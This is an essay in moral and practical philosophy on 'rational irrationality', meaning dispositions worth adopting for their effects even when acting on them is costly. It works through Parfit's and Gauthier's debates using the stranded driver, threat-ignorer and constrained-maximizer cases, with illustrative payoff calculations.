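# Rational irrationality: adopting dispositions for their effects and keeping them when they cost

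## What is a disposition adopted for its effects?

Rational irrationality is a topic in the philosophy of practical reason, with roots in bargaining theory. Derek Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, used the phrase for cases in which a person has good reason to make himself into someone who will sometimes act irrationally. Most such cases are ordinary. If others know that a person keeps his promises even at a loss, they will make him offers that they would withhold from someone who keeps promises only when it benefits him. He benefits from a disposition, which is a standing tendency to act in a certain way in certain circumstances, even when the act leaves him worse off. The difficulty comes later, when he has already received the benefit and still has to do the act that leaves him worse off.

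In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960), the economist Thomas Schelling describes a kidnapper who would like to release his prisoner but fears that the prisoner would inform on him. The prisoner would gladly promise silence, but both men can see that nothing would hold him to it after his release. Schelling writes that they may search desperately for a way to commit him and not find one, although both would gain from it. He compares this to a corporation's legal "right" to be sued. Nobody wants a lawsuit, but a firm that no one could sue would find it hard to borrow money or sign a contract, because its promises would be worthless.

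The prisoner could give the kidnapper a means of blackmailing him, either by confessing to something he has already done or, if he has nothing to confess, by doing something compromising in the kidnapper's presence. He could also escape if he were the kind of person who would keep the promise. Schelling does not offer the prisoner this second option, but earlier in the same chapter he imagines a population in which some people belong to a cult that treats the words "cross my heart" as absolutely binding. Members have the advantage in any negotiation. A buyer from the cult who values a house at $20,000 can say "cross my heart" and offer $16,000, and everyone knows the offer is final, while a seller outside the cult who asks for $19,000 is only bargaining. A prisoner from the cult could swear to keep silent, and the kidnapper would believe him and could let him go.

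The two solutions differ once the prisoner has been released. If the kidnapper holds blackmail material, informing would ruin the prisoner, so even a purely self-interested man would keep quiet. The material is a commitment device, an arrangement outside the agent's will that removes a later option or attaches a penalty to it. Suppose instead that the prisoner has handed over nothing and fears no curse for breaking an oath, but is disposed to keep his word. He stays silent even when informing would be better for him. His silence is then a locally worse act, meaning that, judged at the moment of acting and by his own criterion, it has worse effects than an available alternative. A criterion is the standard by which an agent or a theory judges what is best, rational or right.

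### The stranded driver

In Parfit's version of the problem, a man's car breaks down at midnight in a desert. He stops the only other driver, a stranger, and offers him a great reward for a ride home, which he can pay only when they arrive. The stranded man's criterion is what Parfit calls the Self-interest Theory, or S, the view that each person has most reason to do whatever would be best for himself. He is also "never self-denying", Parfit's term for someone who never does what he believes will be worse for him. (He need not be selfish, since the happiness of people he loves may be a large part of his own.) Finally, he is transparent. He cannot deceive others about his dispositions and intentions, because a blush or his tone of voice always gives him away.

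Parfit gives no figures, but suppose the ride is worth 1,000 to the driver, the promised payment costs him 100, and a night in the desert is worth 0. Once he is home, he will have 1,000 if he keeps his money and 900 if he pays, so he will not pay. He already knows this in the desert and cannot hide it, so the stranger knows it too and drives on.

| The driver | Does he get the ride? | Does he pay? | Result |
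|---|---|---|---|
| Never self-denying and transparent | No | Nothing to pay | 0 |
| Trustworthy | Yes | Yes | 900 |
| Never self-denying and a perfect liar | Yes | No | 1,000 |

Parfit argues that the driver cannot solve his problem by simply deciding, in the desert, to pay, because a person cannot decide to do what he knows he will not do. S itself favours the decision, since it would get him home. But the driver knows that once he is at his door, paying will be worse for him, and he knows that he never does what will be worse for him. He therefore knows that he will not pay, and can only wish that he would. If he finds that he can decide to pay after all, he must believe that he would sometimes do what will be worse for him. Parfit assumes that he would believe this only if it were true, in which case he has already acquired the disposition he lacked and the problem is gone.

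David Gauthier's *Assure and Threaten* (1994) reaches the same obstacle through a story adapted from Hume. Two farmers would each do better if they harvested together. One farmer's crops ripen next week and the other's a week later. The first farmer needs help now and could return it afterwards, but he is selling his farm and retiring to Florida, so he has no reputation to protect, and he is indifferent to his neighbour. Once he has been helped, returning the help would take work and gain him nothing. The neighbour can work this out, so both harvest alone.

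According to Gauthier, the first farmer can return the help, in the sense that only his reasons stand in the way. But because he expects to refuse, he cannot sincerely assure the other farmer that he will help, since that would require him to intend to help and believe that he will. For the same reason, a driver who has to be sincere cannot get the top figure in the driver's table. People do promise sincerely and then break their word, but nobody can plan at the outset to do both.

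Whether the driver does better by being trustworthy depends on how transparent he is. Parfit grants that it may be best of all to seem trustworthy while remaining never self-denying, which is how the liar gets his 1,000. But most people are translucent, or partly transparent. Suppose that the stranger believes every honest promise and sees through a false one with probability *p*. The liar can then expect 1,000 × (1 − *p*) and the trustworthy man gets 900, so trustworthiness does better once *p* is above 0.1. This threshold is the cost of keeping the promise divided by the value of what the promise buys. If the stranger wanted 600 instead of 100, *p* would have to be above 0.6. The argument therefore does not need people to be fully transparent, but it is much stronger when keeping a promise costs little compared with what the promise buys.

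### Three moments

The driver, the farmer and the prisoner go through the same sequence. Each adopts a disposition, or already has it, and receives a benefit because of it. Later he faces an act that the disposition calls for but that is worse for him. By then the benefit is in the past, and nothing he does can change it. The stranger responded to what the driver was like at midnight and cannot respond to what happens at the door. Parfit (2001) writes in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* that the success of such an arrangement depends on the disposition and not on the acts, which are "merely the unwelcome side-effects".

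The driver would do best if he were trustworthy in the desert and then lost the trait on the road. If that happened by accident, he would end up with 1,000. But he cannot plan it, because he is transparent and the plan would show.

Threats follow the sequence only part of the way. Gauthier imagines two farms on one lane. The farmer at the far end wants to stop helping to maintain the stretch that both use, reckoning that his neighbour needs it and will keep it up alone. The neighbour threatens to let it go to ruin. If the threat works, the neighbour never has to carry it out; if it fails, he must let his own road go to ruin or back down. A successful threat therefore spares the agent the kind of self-damaging act that a successful promise commits him to. RAND's *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (1968), a lecture from 1959, treats threats as inherently hard to believe, because carrying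 one out usually hurts the person who made it. Its remedies include binding oneself irrevocably and appearing to be irrational.

### Where the benefit comes from

In every case so far, the agent gains because someone else believes his promise or threat. This is the most common source of benefit in this literature, but there are others, and an argument that works for one source may fail for another.

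Sometimes the intention alone earns the reward. In *The Toxin Puzzle*, Gregory Kavka (1983) imagined a billionaire who pays people to intend to drink a toxin that would make them ill for a day, and who does not mind whether they drink it. The stranger in the desert wants his 100, but nobody in Kavka's case wants anyone to drink the toxin.

A motive can also improve the life of the person who has it, even if no one else can detect it. Parfit's example is Kate, a writer whose strongest desire is that her books be as good as possible. The desire makes her work rewarding, but it also drives her to work until she collapses, and she is then depressed for a time. Kate believes that happiness is what makes a life go well, so by her own criterion overworking is worse for her. She could stop only if she cared much less about her books, and then the work would bore her, which would be worse still. The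 three moments don't come one after another in this case, because the benefits and the acts that harm her are mixed together through her working life.

The remaining source is protection from temptation. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, a short note on his own book, Schelling lists self-discipline among the book's subjects, alongside military discipline and the discipline of children. A man who has decided to give up smoking expects that after dinner he will want a cigarette and will think that one does no harm. He forms a resolution, an intention meant to withstand a later inclination to do otherwise. The smoker's refusals themselves protect his health, whereas paying the stranger does nothing for the driver, who is already home. Refusing looks worse to the smoker only after dinner, when he has grounds to distrust his judgement. This makes holding firm easier to defend, but a defence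 that relies on this difference will not apply to the desert case.

### Intentions, policies and reopening

An intention concerns a particular act, as when the trustworthy driver intends to pay this stranger 100 on arrival. His disposition is broader, and he has it even when he has no promise to keep. A policy is broader still. It is a complete rule for what an agent will do in each situation it might meet. The driver's policy might be to pay after a ride home, to pay nothing after a night in the desert, and to refuse if the stranger raises his price at the door. Gauthier uses "policy" for something less complete, such as a firm's practice of retaliating whenever a competitor cuts prices. One round of retaliation may lose the firm money, even counting the effect on its reputation, but the firm may still do better over all the rounds than it would have without the practice.

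Reopening means considering afresh whether to act on a disposition, promise or plan that one has already adopted. The driver can reconsider at his door and still pay, so reopening is not yet a breach. But if he reconsiders by S alone, he will compare 1,000 with 900 and keep the money, and a transparent man who is prone to reconsider in that way gets no ride. The disposition that is worth 900 to him must therefore include some resistance to reopening, at least where the only ground for it is a cost he foresaw. It need not resist reopening on every ground, and Gauthier allows that people may reasonably change their minds when the situation turns out not to be what they took it for, or when their values have changed. If the driver discovers on the way home that the stranger had sabotaged his car, he has a reason to reconsider other than saving the 100.

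This is also why a disposition that has become disadvantageous differs from one that was a mistake from the start. The driver knew the price when he promised, and after paying he is still 900 better off than if he had spent the night in his car in the desert. Had he promised 1,200 for the same ride, keeping his word would leave him 200 worse off than staying there, and he could have worked that out before he promised. Gauthier calls an assurance foolish if the agent would expect to be worse off honouring it than if he had never offered it.

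Bad luck is an intermediate case. In another version of Gauthier's harvest example, cooperation is worth 8 to the first farmer with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2. Without cooperation he has 5. If he gives an assurance and honours it, his expectation is 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 0 = 6.4, so the assurance is a good bet. He cannot make it safer by promising to help only if his luck is good, because the neighbour would turn that promise down. The neighbour has 9 without cooperation, and would get 10 from an exchange of help and 0 from helping for nothing, so he would expect only 8 from a conditional promise. So the farmer promises unconditionally, and then has bad luck. Although he was right to promise, on what he knew, he ends with 0 if he honours the promise, when he would have had 5 by saying nothing.

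Parfit's 2001 essay distinguishes three questions about a disposition: whether it was reasonable to acquire it, whether having acquired it has made one's life go better on the whole, and whether it is good to have it now. For the driver at his door, the answers are yes, yes and no. For the unlucky farmer they are yes, no and no, and for the man who promised 1,200 they are all no. A driver who gave up his dispositions as soon as the third answer became no would stop being trustworthy when he reached home, and a stranger who could foresee this would leave him in the desert.

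## Can a theory rightly tell people to become disposed to break it?

According to S, the stranded driver has most reason to become trustworthy. But once he is trustworthy, he will pay the stranger at his door, which is irrational according to S. S therefore implies that he should become disposed to act against it. Parfit opens *Reasons and Persons* by asking whether such a theory fails on its own terms. He argues that it does not, and that the same defence applies to Consequentialism (C), the view that the one ultimate moral aim is for outcomes to be as good as possible.

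Parfit defines self-defeat in terms of the aims that a theory T gives people, or their T-given aims. T is indirectly individually self-defeating when someone who tries to achieve his T-given aims achieves them worse on the whole. It is indirectly collectively self-defeating when several people try to achieve their T-given aims and, as a result, these aims are achieved worse on the whole. The same theory may be self-defeating for some people during some periods of their lives and serve everyone else well.

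Parfit sets aside cases in which people who follow S do worse only because they make mistakes. Suppose that a man who follows S steals whenever he believes that nobody will catch him, misjudges the risk, and spends years in prison. Honesty would have been better for him, but only because he is a poor judge of risk, which is no fault of the theory. Parfit is interested in people who never choose a worse act and still do worse than they would with some other disposition. The driver in the desert, for example, makes no mistake all night but is stuck there because of his disposition.

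The other main case is Kate, the writer who works herself into exhaustion and depression. Her overwork counts as worse for her only because she judges her life by its happiness. Someone who thinks a life goes best when it fulfils a person's strongest desires can deny that Kate harms herself, since she most wants to write good books and the overwork improves them. Parfit includes the driver for these readers, because a night in the desert is a loss on any plausible theory of self-interest.

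### Why S does not fail in its own terms

S's implications for acts and for dispositions seem at first to conflict. Under S, it is irrational for anyone to do what he believes will be worse for him, so the supremely rational disposition is to be never self-denying. But people can change their dispositions by forming habits, changing jobs, moving house or having children, and under S these changes are judged by their effects, like any other act. S therefore implies that it would be irrational for Kate and the driver to become or remain never self-denying, and that they should get rid of this disposition if they can, even though S also implies that it is the most rational one.

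Parfit denies that this is a contradiction. Every theory of rationality gives people the formal aim of being rational, but theories differ in the substantive aims they add. S adds only one, that a person's own life go as well as possible. Having the supremely rational disposition serves that aim only if it improves the person's life, and for Kate and the driver it makes life worse. Parfit argues that people can still have reason to care about being rational when it is only a means, because a means can matter a great deal, as a rock does to a man who clings to it to escape death.

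The driver's night in the desert is bad by S's standard, but it results from a disposition that S gives him reason to lose. If a doctor tells a patient to move to a healthier climate, and the patient stays and dies, the advice is not to blame. But if the harm comes from the acts that a theory recommends, Parfit calls the theory directly self-defeating, and he thinks that this might refute it. He argues that C is immune because it gives everyone the same aims, so people whose acts jointly produce the best outcome must all have followed it. Temkin (2016), in *On the Nature and Structure of Self‐Interest, Morality and Practical Reasoning*, disputes this, arguing that theories with this structure may be seriously self-defeating, depending on the nature of the good.

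In *Are egoism and consequentialism self-refuting?*, Crisp (2013) defends both theories more strongly than Parfit does, concluding that neither, if properly stated, is even indirectly self-defeating. Parfit's own definition gives this some support, because it concerns someone who *tries* to achieve his aims. A driver who tries intelligently, and who can change himself, will become trustworthy and get home. He fails only if trying means choosing every separate act by S. The disagreement may therefore be partly about words. Settling it would leave the harder problem that the driver who gets home will still do something S counts as irrational.

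### A drug against armed robbery

Parfit argues that every plausible theory of rationality must sometimes recommend that someone cause himself to act irrationally. He supports this with a case he calls "Schelling's Answer to Armed Robbery". A robber breaks into a house and hears the owner calling the police, who cannot arrive in less than fifteen minutes. He orders the owner to open a safe full of gold within five minutes, or he will start shooting the owner's children one by one. If the owner hands over the gold, the robber still has a reason to kill the whole family, because they could describe his car to the police. Refusing is no better, because the robber may well shoot one child to show that he is serious.

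The owner has a drug that makes a person very irrational for a short time. He drinks it, reels about the room, says that he loves his children, and therefore asks the robber to kill them. When the robber tortures him, the owner says that it is agony and asks him to go on. Threats no longer work on the owner. The robber can only flee, and he has less reason to kill the owner, who is too irrational to write down his number plate.

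The owner was rational to take the drug, but he acts irrationally under its influence. Parfit uses this case to refute a claim he labels G1. According to G1, if it would be rational for someone to cause himself to have a motive, and irrational to cause himself to lose it, then it cannot be irrational for him to act on it. While the robber is in the house, the owner's drugged state meets both conditions, yet his acts are very irrational.

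Gauthier objected that the raving is useful because it convinces the robber, and that useful acts are rational on anyone's view. Parfit changed the story in his 2001 essay to meet this objection. The robber now sees the owner take the drug and already knows what it does, so he needs no further proof. The owner still burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them, and beats his children because he loves them. Neither act does any good. The benefit comes entirely from his drugged state, as the driver's benefit came from his being trustworthy.

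G1 allows no exceptions, so one counterexample refutes it. The robbery case gives weaker support to Parfit's view of Kate and the driver, who are sober and know what they are doing. A defender of G1 could restrict it to people in their right minds, and the robbery would not be a counterexample to the restricted claim. He could even argue that the drugged man cannot respond to reasons at all, so his behaviour is no more irrational than a sleepwalker's. Parfit needs a case in which the agent is sane and acts freely, and he gives one later, in his discussion of morality.

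### Can S demand the impossible?

Kate thinks that her overwork is irrational but that she is not. Her motives are among the best she could have, and she thinks they are worth an occasional collapse. Some invented figures for her lifetime happiness show why she cannot avoid these collapses.

| Kate's course | What she does that S counts as irrational | Happiness |
|---|---|---|
| She keeps her devotion to her books | Sometimes overworks | 80 |
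| She makes herself care much less | Gives up motives that were better for her | 50 |
| She keeps her devotion and always stops in time | Nothing | 100, but no such life is open to her |

Kate does something irrational, according to S, whichever of the two available lives she leads. Critics can appeal to the principle that "ought" implies "can". They can argue that if nobody in her position can avoid acting irrationally, S seems to require the impossible and so must be wrong.

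Parfit first replies that, in the relevant sense of "can", a person could not have done something only if it would have been impossible *whatever* her desires had been. Kate would have stopped work last night if she had cared less about her books, so she could have stopped, and the principle does not excuse her. Suppose that a person's desires and dispositions cause everything he does, which Parfit calls Psychological Determinism. It was then causally impossible for Kate to stop, given how much she cared. But every irrational or wrong act has causes of the same sort, so if causal impossibility excused Kate, it would excuse everyone for every such act.

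If determinism is false, she may be able to stop by an act of will even when her devotion is strongest. Parfit compares this to drinking iced water slowly, to enjoy it more, when intensely thirsty. She could stop, but it would be very hard, and it would be irrational for her to change her desires to make it easier. In that case, he says, she is irrational only in a very weak sense.

This deals with a single night's overwork but not with Kate's life as a whole, because no set of desires would let her avoid every irrational act. Parfit concedes the point in an endnote on the parallel problem for C, though he thinks it misleading to put it this way. He contrasts C with the principle that it is always wrong to fail to save a life. Someone who could save either of two people, but not both, would act wrongly by that principle whatever he desired or did, and we can plausibly blame the principle.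 The predicament in C comes from a conflict between the best set of acts and the best set of motives. Parfit suggests that the fault there may lie in the world, borrowing Thomas Nagel's view that the world can present people with moral problems that have no innocent solution.

Mintoff (1996), in *Is the Self-Interest Theory Self-Defeating?*, holds that unavoidable irrationality is a good objection to S and that each of Parfit's responses to it is inadequate. The objection seems strongest at the concession in the endnote. Parfit's own test for "could not have done otherwise" is that doing otherwise would have been impossible whatever one's desires, and by that test nobody in Kate's position could have avoided acting irrationally at some point. Calling this an unusual kind of impossibility does not yet explain why the principle should not apply to it.

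A better reply is to consider S's demands one act at a time. When Kate could have weakened her devotion, she was able to keep it. On any night when she overworks, she is able to stop. S assesses each act against the alternatives open to her at the time, and never requires an act that she could not do. To derive an impossible demand, the critic must add that if she ought to do each of these things, she ought to do all of them together, and a defender of S can reject that step. S also still gives her advice. As Parfit wrote in 2001, people who cannot do everything that S counts as rational "must do the best we can", which for Kate means the life worth 80. A drawback of this reply is that it makes "irrational" a milder criticism than it sounds, since the word can apply to someone who has arranged her life as well as she could.

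Anyone who finds that drawback too serious can weaken the theory a little. In the same endnote, Parfit revises C so that making the outcome worse is wrong only when the person could have avoided it in a way that did not itself make the outcome worse. One could revise S in the same way. On many nights Kate could have gone to bed on time and remained just as devoted to her books, so most of her overwork would still count as irrational, but she would escape blame for the series as a whole. Parfit thinks the revision makes little difference to C, and it would make little difference to S.

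### Pure do-gooders

C applies to anything that can make outcomes better or worse, including people's motives and acts. According to C, each person ought to do whatever would make the outcome best, and anyone who does what he believes will make it worse acts wrongly. Parfit calls someone who is always disposed to follow C a pure do-gooder. He assumes, without trying to prove it, that a world of pure do-gooders would be worse than a world of people with certain other motives, even if the do-gooders never chose the wrong act. Most happiness comes from acting on strong desires, such as love for particular people and the wish to work well. Pure do-gooders would seldom act on these desires, because they would nearly always be trying to improve the world at large.

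Parfit adds that people deceive themselves about the effects of what they want to do. If I want a man dead, I can easily persuade myself that the world would be better without him. So it is better for people to have a strong disposition not to kill, which gives way only when they believe that killing would make the outcome very much better. This second reason fits his argument less well than the first, because the harm comes from misjudged killings, much as the thief's harm came from misjudged thefts, and Parfit had set such cases aside.

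S and C also differ in how often the harm occurs. Many people's lives go worse because they are never, or hardly ever, self-denying, but there are very few pure do-gooders. In a world with as much preventable suffering as this one, a few more might do a great deal of good. Parfit accepted in January 1983 that C might tell him to try to become one. So the argument that C recommends other motives applies to most people, not everyone, and depends on what the rest of the population is like.

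It does cover Clare, a Consequentialist whose love for her child belongs to one of the best sets of motives she could have. She chooses to give her child some benefit rather than give a much greater benefit to an unfortunate stranger. She knows that this is wrong by her own theory. Her defence follows Kate's. She acted from a love that it would be wrong for her to lose, so she need not think herself a bad person, feel remorse, or resolve to do better next time. Parfit calls this blameless wrongdoing.

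The phrase sounds like a contradiction, especially since Parfit said earlier in the chapter that by "wrong" he would usually mean "subjectively wrong, or blameworthy". Clare's act is subjectively wrong because she believes that it makes the outcome worse, but under C, whether anyone should blame her depends on the effects of blaming her. Blame does good when it improves someone's motives, and Clare's are already among the best available. In most cases, a person who knowingly makes things worse does not have motives like hers, and the ordinary link between wrongdoing and blame then holds under C.

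Clare's defence is harder to sustain in a second case, where she can save either her child's life or the lives of several strangers, and she saves her child. So many deaths may outweigh all the good her love has done, and it would then have been better on the whole if she had never loved him. Clare can answer that she had no reason to expect such a choice, so it was right, given what she knew, to let herself love her child. She can also answer that once she faced the choice, she could not have stopped loving him in time. A love that stopped whenever more lives were at stake might be better than the ordinary kind, but human beings are not capable of it. An agent who foresaw the choice could not give the first answer, and an agent who could change its motives at will could not give the second.

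### Causing oneself to act wrongly

Parfit argues that a moral theory can recommend that someone bring about his own future wrongdoing, though many people will feel that it cannot. His example does not assume C. A man with a public career once exposed a criminal, who is now free and wants revenge. The criminal threatens to kill the man's children unless he does something obscene on camera. The man has good reason to believe that the criminal will carry out the threat if he refuses and spare the children if he agrees. He also knows that the criminal will then threaten to send the film to a journalist unless he helps with minor crimes, and that he, being no saint, will help in order to save his career.

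He ought to let the criminal make the film, since his children's lives matter more than the minor crimes. But he acts wrongly when he later helps with those crimes merely to save his career. To complete the parallel with the robbery, Parfit adds that if the man frees himself from the blackmail by giving up his career, the criminal's gang will kill the children. If he only refuses to help with the crimes, he loses his career and nothing worse happens. So it was right for him to acquire the disposition to help, and it would be wrong for him to lose it, but it is still wrong for him to act on it.

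Unlike the man in the robbery, this man is sane and acts voluntarily. His case therefore shows, at least for morality, that an act does not become right just because it comes from a disposition the person ought to have. The case is less helpful on blame, because the man seems open to some criticism each time he puts his career first. Clare's claim to be blameless still has to rest on her own argument.

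### Theories that recommend disbelief in themselves

So far the people in these cases have kept their theory and changed only their motives. That may be impossible for some of them. Suppose the driver cannot bring himself to do anything he believes is irrational. He can then become trustworthy only if he comes to believe that keeping a promise at a loss is rational, which is false according to S. S would then imply that he should, if he can, stop believing S. Parfit calls a theory self-effacing when it implies that everyone should believe some other theory instead.

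This advice would be hard to follow, because nobody can believe something merely because the belief would be useful. Parfit imagines a hypnotist who implants the new belief and removes all memory of the hypnosis. People might need similar methods to acquire the beliefs that C tells them to have. Perhaps people steal less, and the outcome is better, if they think theft is wrong in itself and feel remorse when they steal. Some versions of C, on which theft is bad only for its effects, would then imply that people should believe it is wrong in itself.

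Parfit argues that a theory could tell people to become disposed to break it and still be the best theory. He imagines that Satan knows which theory of rationality is best and arranges matters so that believing it has bad effects by that theory's own standard. People would then do better not to believe the best theory, whatever it is. This would be depressing, but it would not show that the theory was mistaken. More generally, whether a belief is useful or harmful is no evidence of whether it is true.

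One can object that a practical theory, unlike a theory about the stars, is meant to guide people, so if it ends up guiding nobody, it is hard to see how it succeeds. In *Should Ethics Be Impersonal*, Adams (1989) begins his discussion of Parfit's book by asking what a moral theory must do to succeed. Bernard Williams had pressed the objection against C in particular. He argued that if C were wholly self-effacing, it would determine nothing about how people think, would cease to be effective, and would no longer deserve its name. Parfit replies that C would have determined a great deal, because people who once believed it would have chosen their new moral beliefs by its standard, and those beliefs would go on shaping what they do, with the best possible results.

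This reply works only while the new beliefs have the best results, as Parfit recognizes. If circumstances changed, a morality that once had the best effects might increase the risk of nuclear war, and people who had forgotten why they adopted it would have no reason to revise it. Parfit proposes that a few people continue to believe C and keep evidence of how the others acquired their beliefs, which they could reveal if things went badly. C would then be partly esoteric, a doctrine for the few. Henry Sidgwick, the nineteenth-century utilitarian, had regretfully reached a similar conclusion, and Williams called the result "Government House" Consequentialism because it treats most people like the natives of a colony. Parfit thinks C is probably not self-effacing, or at most partly so.

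Whether the objection succeeds depends on what a moral theory is. If such a theory can simply be true, the effects of believing it do not affect whether it is true. If people construct morality together, a moral theory may have to meet what John Rawls calls the publicity condition, which requires that everyone ought to accept the theory and openly acknowledge it to one another. A self-effacing theory cannot meet that condition. Parfit leaves the choice between these views open. S is less vulnerable to the objection because it is a theory about what each person has reason to do, and nobody has to justify it to anyone else.

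Even if a self-effacing theory can be true, the objection is right about what happens at the moment of action. A driver who has been hypnotized into believing that paying is rational does not consult S when he reaches his door. He pays because of that belief. If S is true, the belief is false, however useful it is. Parfit denies only that the belief's usefulness supports it, and allows that there may be other grounds for it. Gauthier holds that a man who pays from such a disposition acts rationally.

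## If a disposition is worth having, is it rational to act on it?

Parfit and Gauthier agree that the stranded driver should become trustworthy, but disagree about whether it is then rational for him to pay. Gauthier thinks it is, because the driver pays out of a disposition that was rational to have. If Gauthier is right, the driver never does anything irrational, and someone who cares only about his own good can have sufficient reason to keep his word even when doing so leaves him worse off.

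### Constrained maximization

Gauthier (1986) makes his case in *Morals by agreement* with the prisoner's dilemma. Two people who will never meet again each choose whether to cooperate or defect, and neither can influence the other's choice. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Gauthier calls someone who always maximizes his own gain a straightforward maximizer. A constrained maximizer cooperates when he expects the other player to cooperate, and defects against anyone he takes for a straightforward maximizer. According to MacIntosh (1991), in *Preference's Progress*, the most profitable version of this disposition would also exploit people who cooperate with everyone.

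Transparent people would do better as constrained maximizers, because they could find each other and nobody could fool them. For translucent people, the result depends on how often they misjudge each other. Suppose a player gets 1 for exploiting a cooperator, u2 if both cooperate, u1 if neither does, and 0 for cooperating alone. Let r be the share of constrained maximizers in the population, and p the chance that two of them recognize each other when they meet, and so cooperate. Let q be the chance that a constrained maximizer who meets a straightforward maximizer trusts him by mistake, and that the straightforward maximizer sees this and exploits him.

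Everyone can count on u1, the result of mutual defection, except when a meeting turns out better or worse than that. A constrained maximizer gains u2 − u1 when he meets and recognizes another, and loses u1 when a straightforward maximizer exploits him. A straightforward maximizer gains 1 − u1 whenever he exploits someone. Their expectations are therefore:

Constrained: u1 + rp(u2 − u1) − (1 − r)q·u1

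Straightforward: u1 + rq(1 − u1)

Constraint pays when the constrained maximizer's expectation is higher. Subtracting u1 from both expectations and dividing by rq(u2 − u1) turns this condition into:

p/q > (1 − u1)/(u2 − u1) + (1 − r)u1/(r(u2 − u1))

The ratio p/q compares how often constrained maximizers find each other with how often exploiters take advantage of them. On the right, (1 − u1)/(u2 − u1) compares the gain from exploiting someone with the gain from cooperating. The remaining term covers the losses to exploiters, which matter more when cooperators are rare.

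If u1 is 1/3, u2 is 2/3 and half the population are constrained maximizers, the threshold for p/q is 3. When p is 0.8 and q is 0.2, p/q is 4, and constrained maximizers can expect about 0.43, compared with 0.40 for straightforward maximizers. When p is 0.6 and q is 0.3, p/q is 2, and straightforward maximizers do better, with about 0.43 compared with 0.38. For these payoffs the threshold equals 1 + 1/r, so it rises to 11 when one person in ten is a constrained maximizer, and it never falls below 2.

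The calculation treats r as fixed, as it would be for a single newcomer choosing a disposition. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, argues that Gauthier's case holds only for a newcomer who enters a population of simple rule-followers rather than rational actors like himself. If everyone is choosing a disposition at once, r depends on their choices. Where nobody is constrained yet, a lone convert to constraint has no one to cooperate with and can only lose, so a population of straightforward maximizers could stay as it is.

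Even where the inequality holds, it compares only dispositions. Suppose a constrained maximizer learns that his partner has already cooperated. He can now get 1 by defecting or a smaller amount, u2, by cooperating, and the calculation gives him no reason to cooperate.

### From the disposition to the act

To close this gap, Gauthier claims that if a fully rational person's dispositions to choose are rational, her choices must be rational too. Darwall (1986), in *Rational Agent, Rational Act*, calls this the Inheritance Principle, and thinks that Parfit and Gauthier disagree about it because their theories start from different places. Parfit starts from an aim, that one's own life go as well as possible, and judges acts and dispositions separately by how well they serve it, so the two judgements can differ. Gauthier starts, at least in part, from an ideal of the rational person, and counts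 an act as rational because such a person would choose it. Darwall compares this to Kant's ethics, which begins with the good will and works towards a theory of right action.

Darwall also finds a tension in Gauthier's position. The Inheritance Principle can support Gauthier's theory only if he can describe a rational character without relying on a standard that applies equally well to acts. But Gauthier counts a disposition as rational because it serves the agent's interests, and acts can be judged directly by the same standard.

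Promises suit Gauthier's case because many people already think it reasonable to keep one at a loss. Parfit tests the principle on threats. He imagines two transparent people on a desert island. One becomes a threat-fulfiller, someone who always carries out his threats, and tries to enslave the other by threatening to explode a bomb. The other can stay free only by becoming a threat-ignorer, someone who never gives in to threats, since threatening a person who plainly won't respond is pointless. He acquires this disposition, reasonably expecting it to be best for him. Then, in a momentary lapse, the threat-fulfiller says he will blow them both up unless the other gives him a coconut. The threat-ignorer knows they will both die if he refuses.

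Parfit reads Gauthier's earliest statements as holding that it is rational to act on a disposition if one acquired it reasonably believing that it would make one's life go better. The threat-ignorer believed this, so on this view it is rational for him to refuse and die. Gauthier at first accepted this conclusion ("We are unmoved").

Gauthier later required that the person still have reason to believe that acquiring the disposition made his life go better. A man about to die over a coconut normally has no such reason, so he may hand it over. Parfit then changes the story so that the disposition saved the man's life some time ago, perhaps by keeping him from obeying an order that would have killed him. Over his whole life, the man has gained more from being a threat-ignorer than he is about to lose, so on Gauthier's revised principle it is again rational for him to refuse. To rule out the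 objection that death would be better than slavery, Parfit adds that a rescue party has just landed, and the man will soon be free if he gives up the coconut.

Gauthier could avoid this result by saying that acting on a disposition is rational if having it *now* is making one's life go better. The threat-ignorer can then save himself. But the driver at his door no longer gains anything from being trustworthy, so this version gives him no reason to pay. Being trustworthy would still help him if he were negotiating another agreement at that moment, but he may be able to just go inside without paying.

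| What makes the act rational | Refusing the coconut | Refusing it after the disposition once saved his life | Paying the stranger |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reasonable belief when acquiring the disposition | Rational | Rational | Rational |
| Its net benefit over a life | No support | Rational | Rational |
| Its benefit at present | No support | No support | No support |

None of the versions supports paying the stranger without also supporting a pointless death in at least one coconut case. Parfit thinks Gauthier's move to net benefit does little harm to his account of promises, but it seems to do some in the case of the unlucky farmer. If the farmer makes only this one promise in his life, keeping it after his bad luck would leave him worse off than if he had never been trustworthy, so the principle gives him no reason to help. A neighbour who foresaw this would reject his promise.

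Gauthier might say that the threat-ignorer should have made an exception for disastrous threats. But he allows that any exception might have made the disposition less valuable in advance, and Parfit adds that a promise-keeper could then claim exceptions too. Another defence is that the man cannot overcome his disposition, so it cannot be rational for him to do otherwise. Parfit answers this as he did in the case of Kate's overwork, and Gauthier agrees elsewhere that this kind of causal impossibility does not matter.

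Parfit also has an argument that uses only Gauthier's standard. The man would benefit from being disposed to lose his other dispositions whenever they became disastrous. By Gauthier's standard, it would be rational to act on that disposition, and so to stop ignoring threats. The argument works once the rescuers have landed, since by then he needs no protection from slavery. It works less well earlier, because the threat-fulfiller could see that the man gives in when the danger is great enough, and would only have to make every threat deadly.

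### Can a useful belief about rationality make itself true?

Gauthier also argues from the effects of accepting his view. In its original form, this argument starts from S. People would do better if they stopped believing S and believed Gauthier's view instead, so S implies that they should. Gauthier concluded that his view was the true one.

Shelly Kagan pointed out a dilemma in a letter to Parfit. If S is true, Gauthier's view is false, because the two contradict each other. If S is false, it does not matter what S implies people should believe. Either way, S cannot support a belief that contradicts it.

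Gauthier later stopped relying on S and argued directly that people should accept his view. Parfit again replies that a useful belief may be false. Gauthier seems to accept this elsewhere, when he imagines a demon who rewards people for holding certain beliefs about rationality and concedes that those beliefs could still be false. In Parfit's example, the demon rewards the belief that nobody acts rationally unless he is called Bertie and is wearing a pink bow tie. Even without a demon, one belief about rationality might benefit some people and a contradictory belief might benefit others, but the two beliefs could not both be true.

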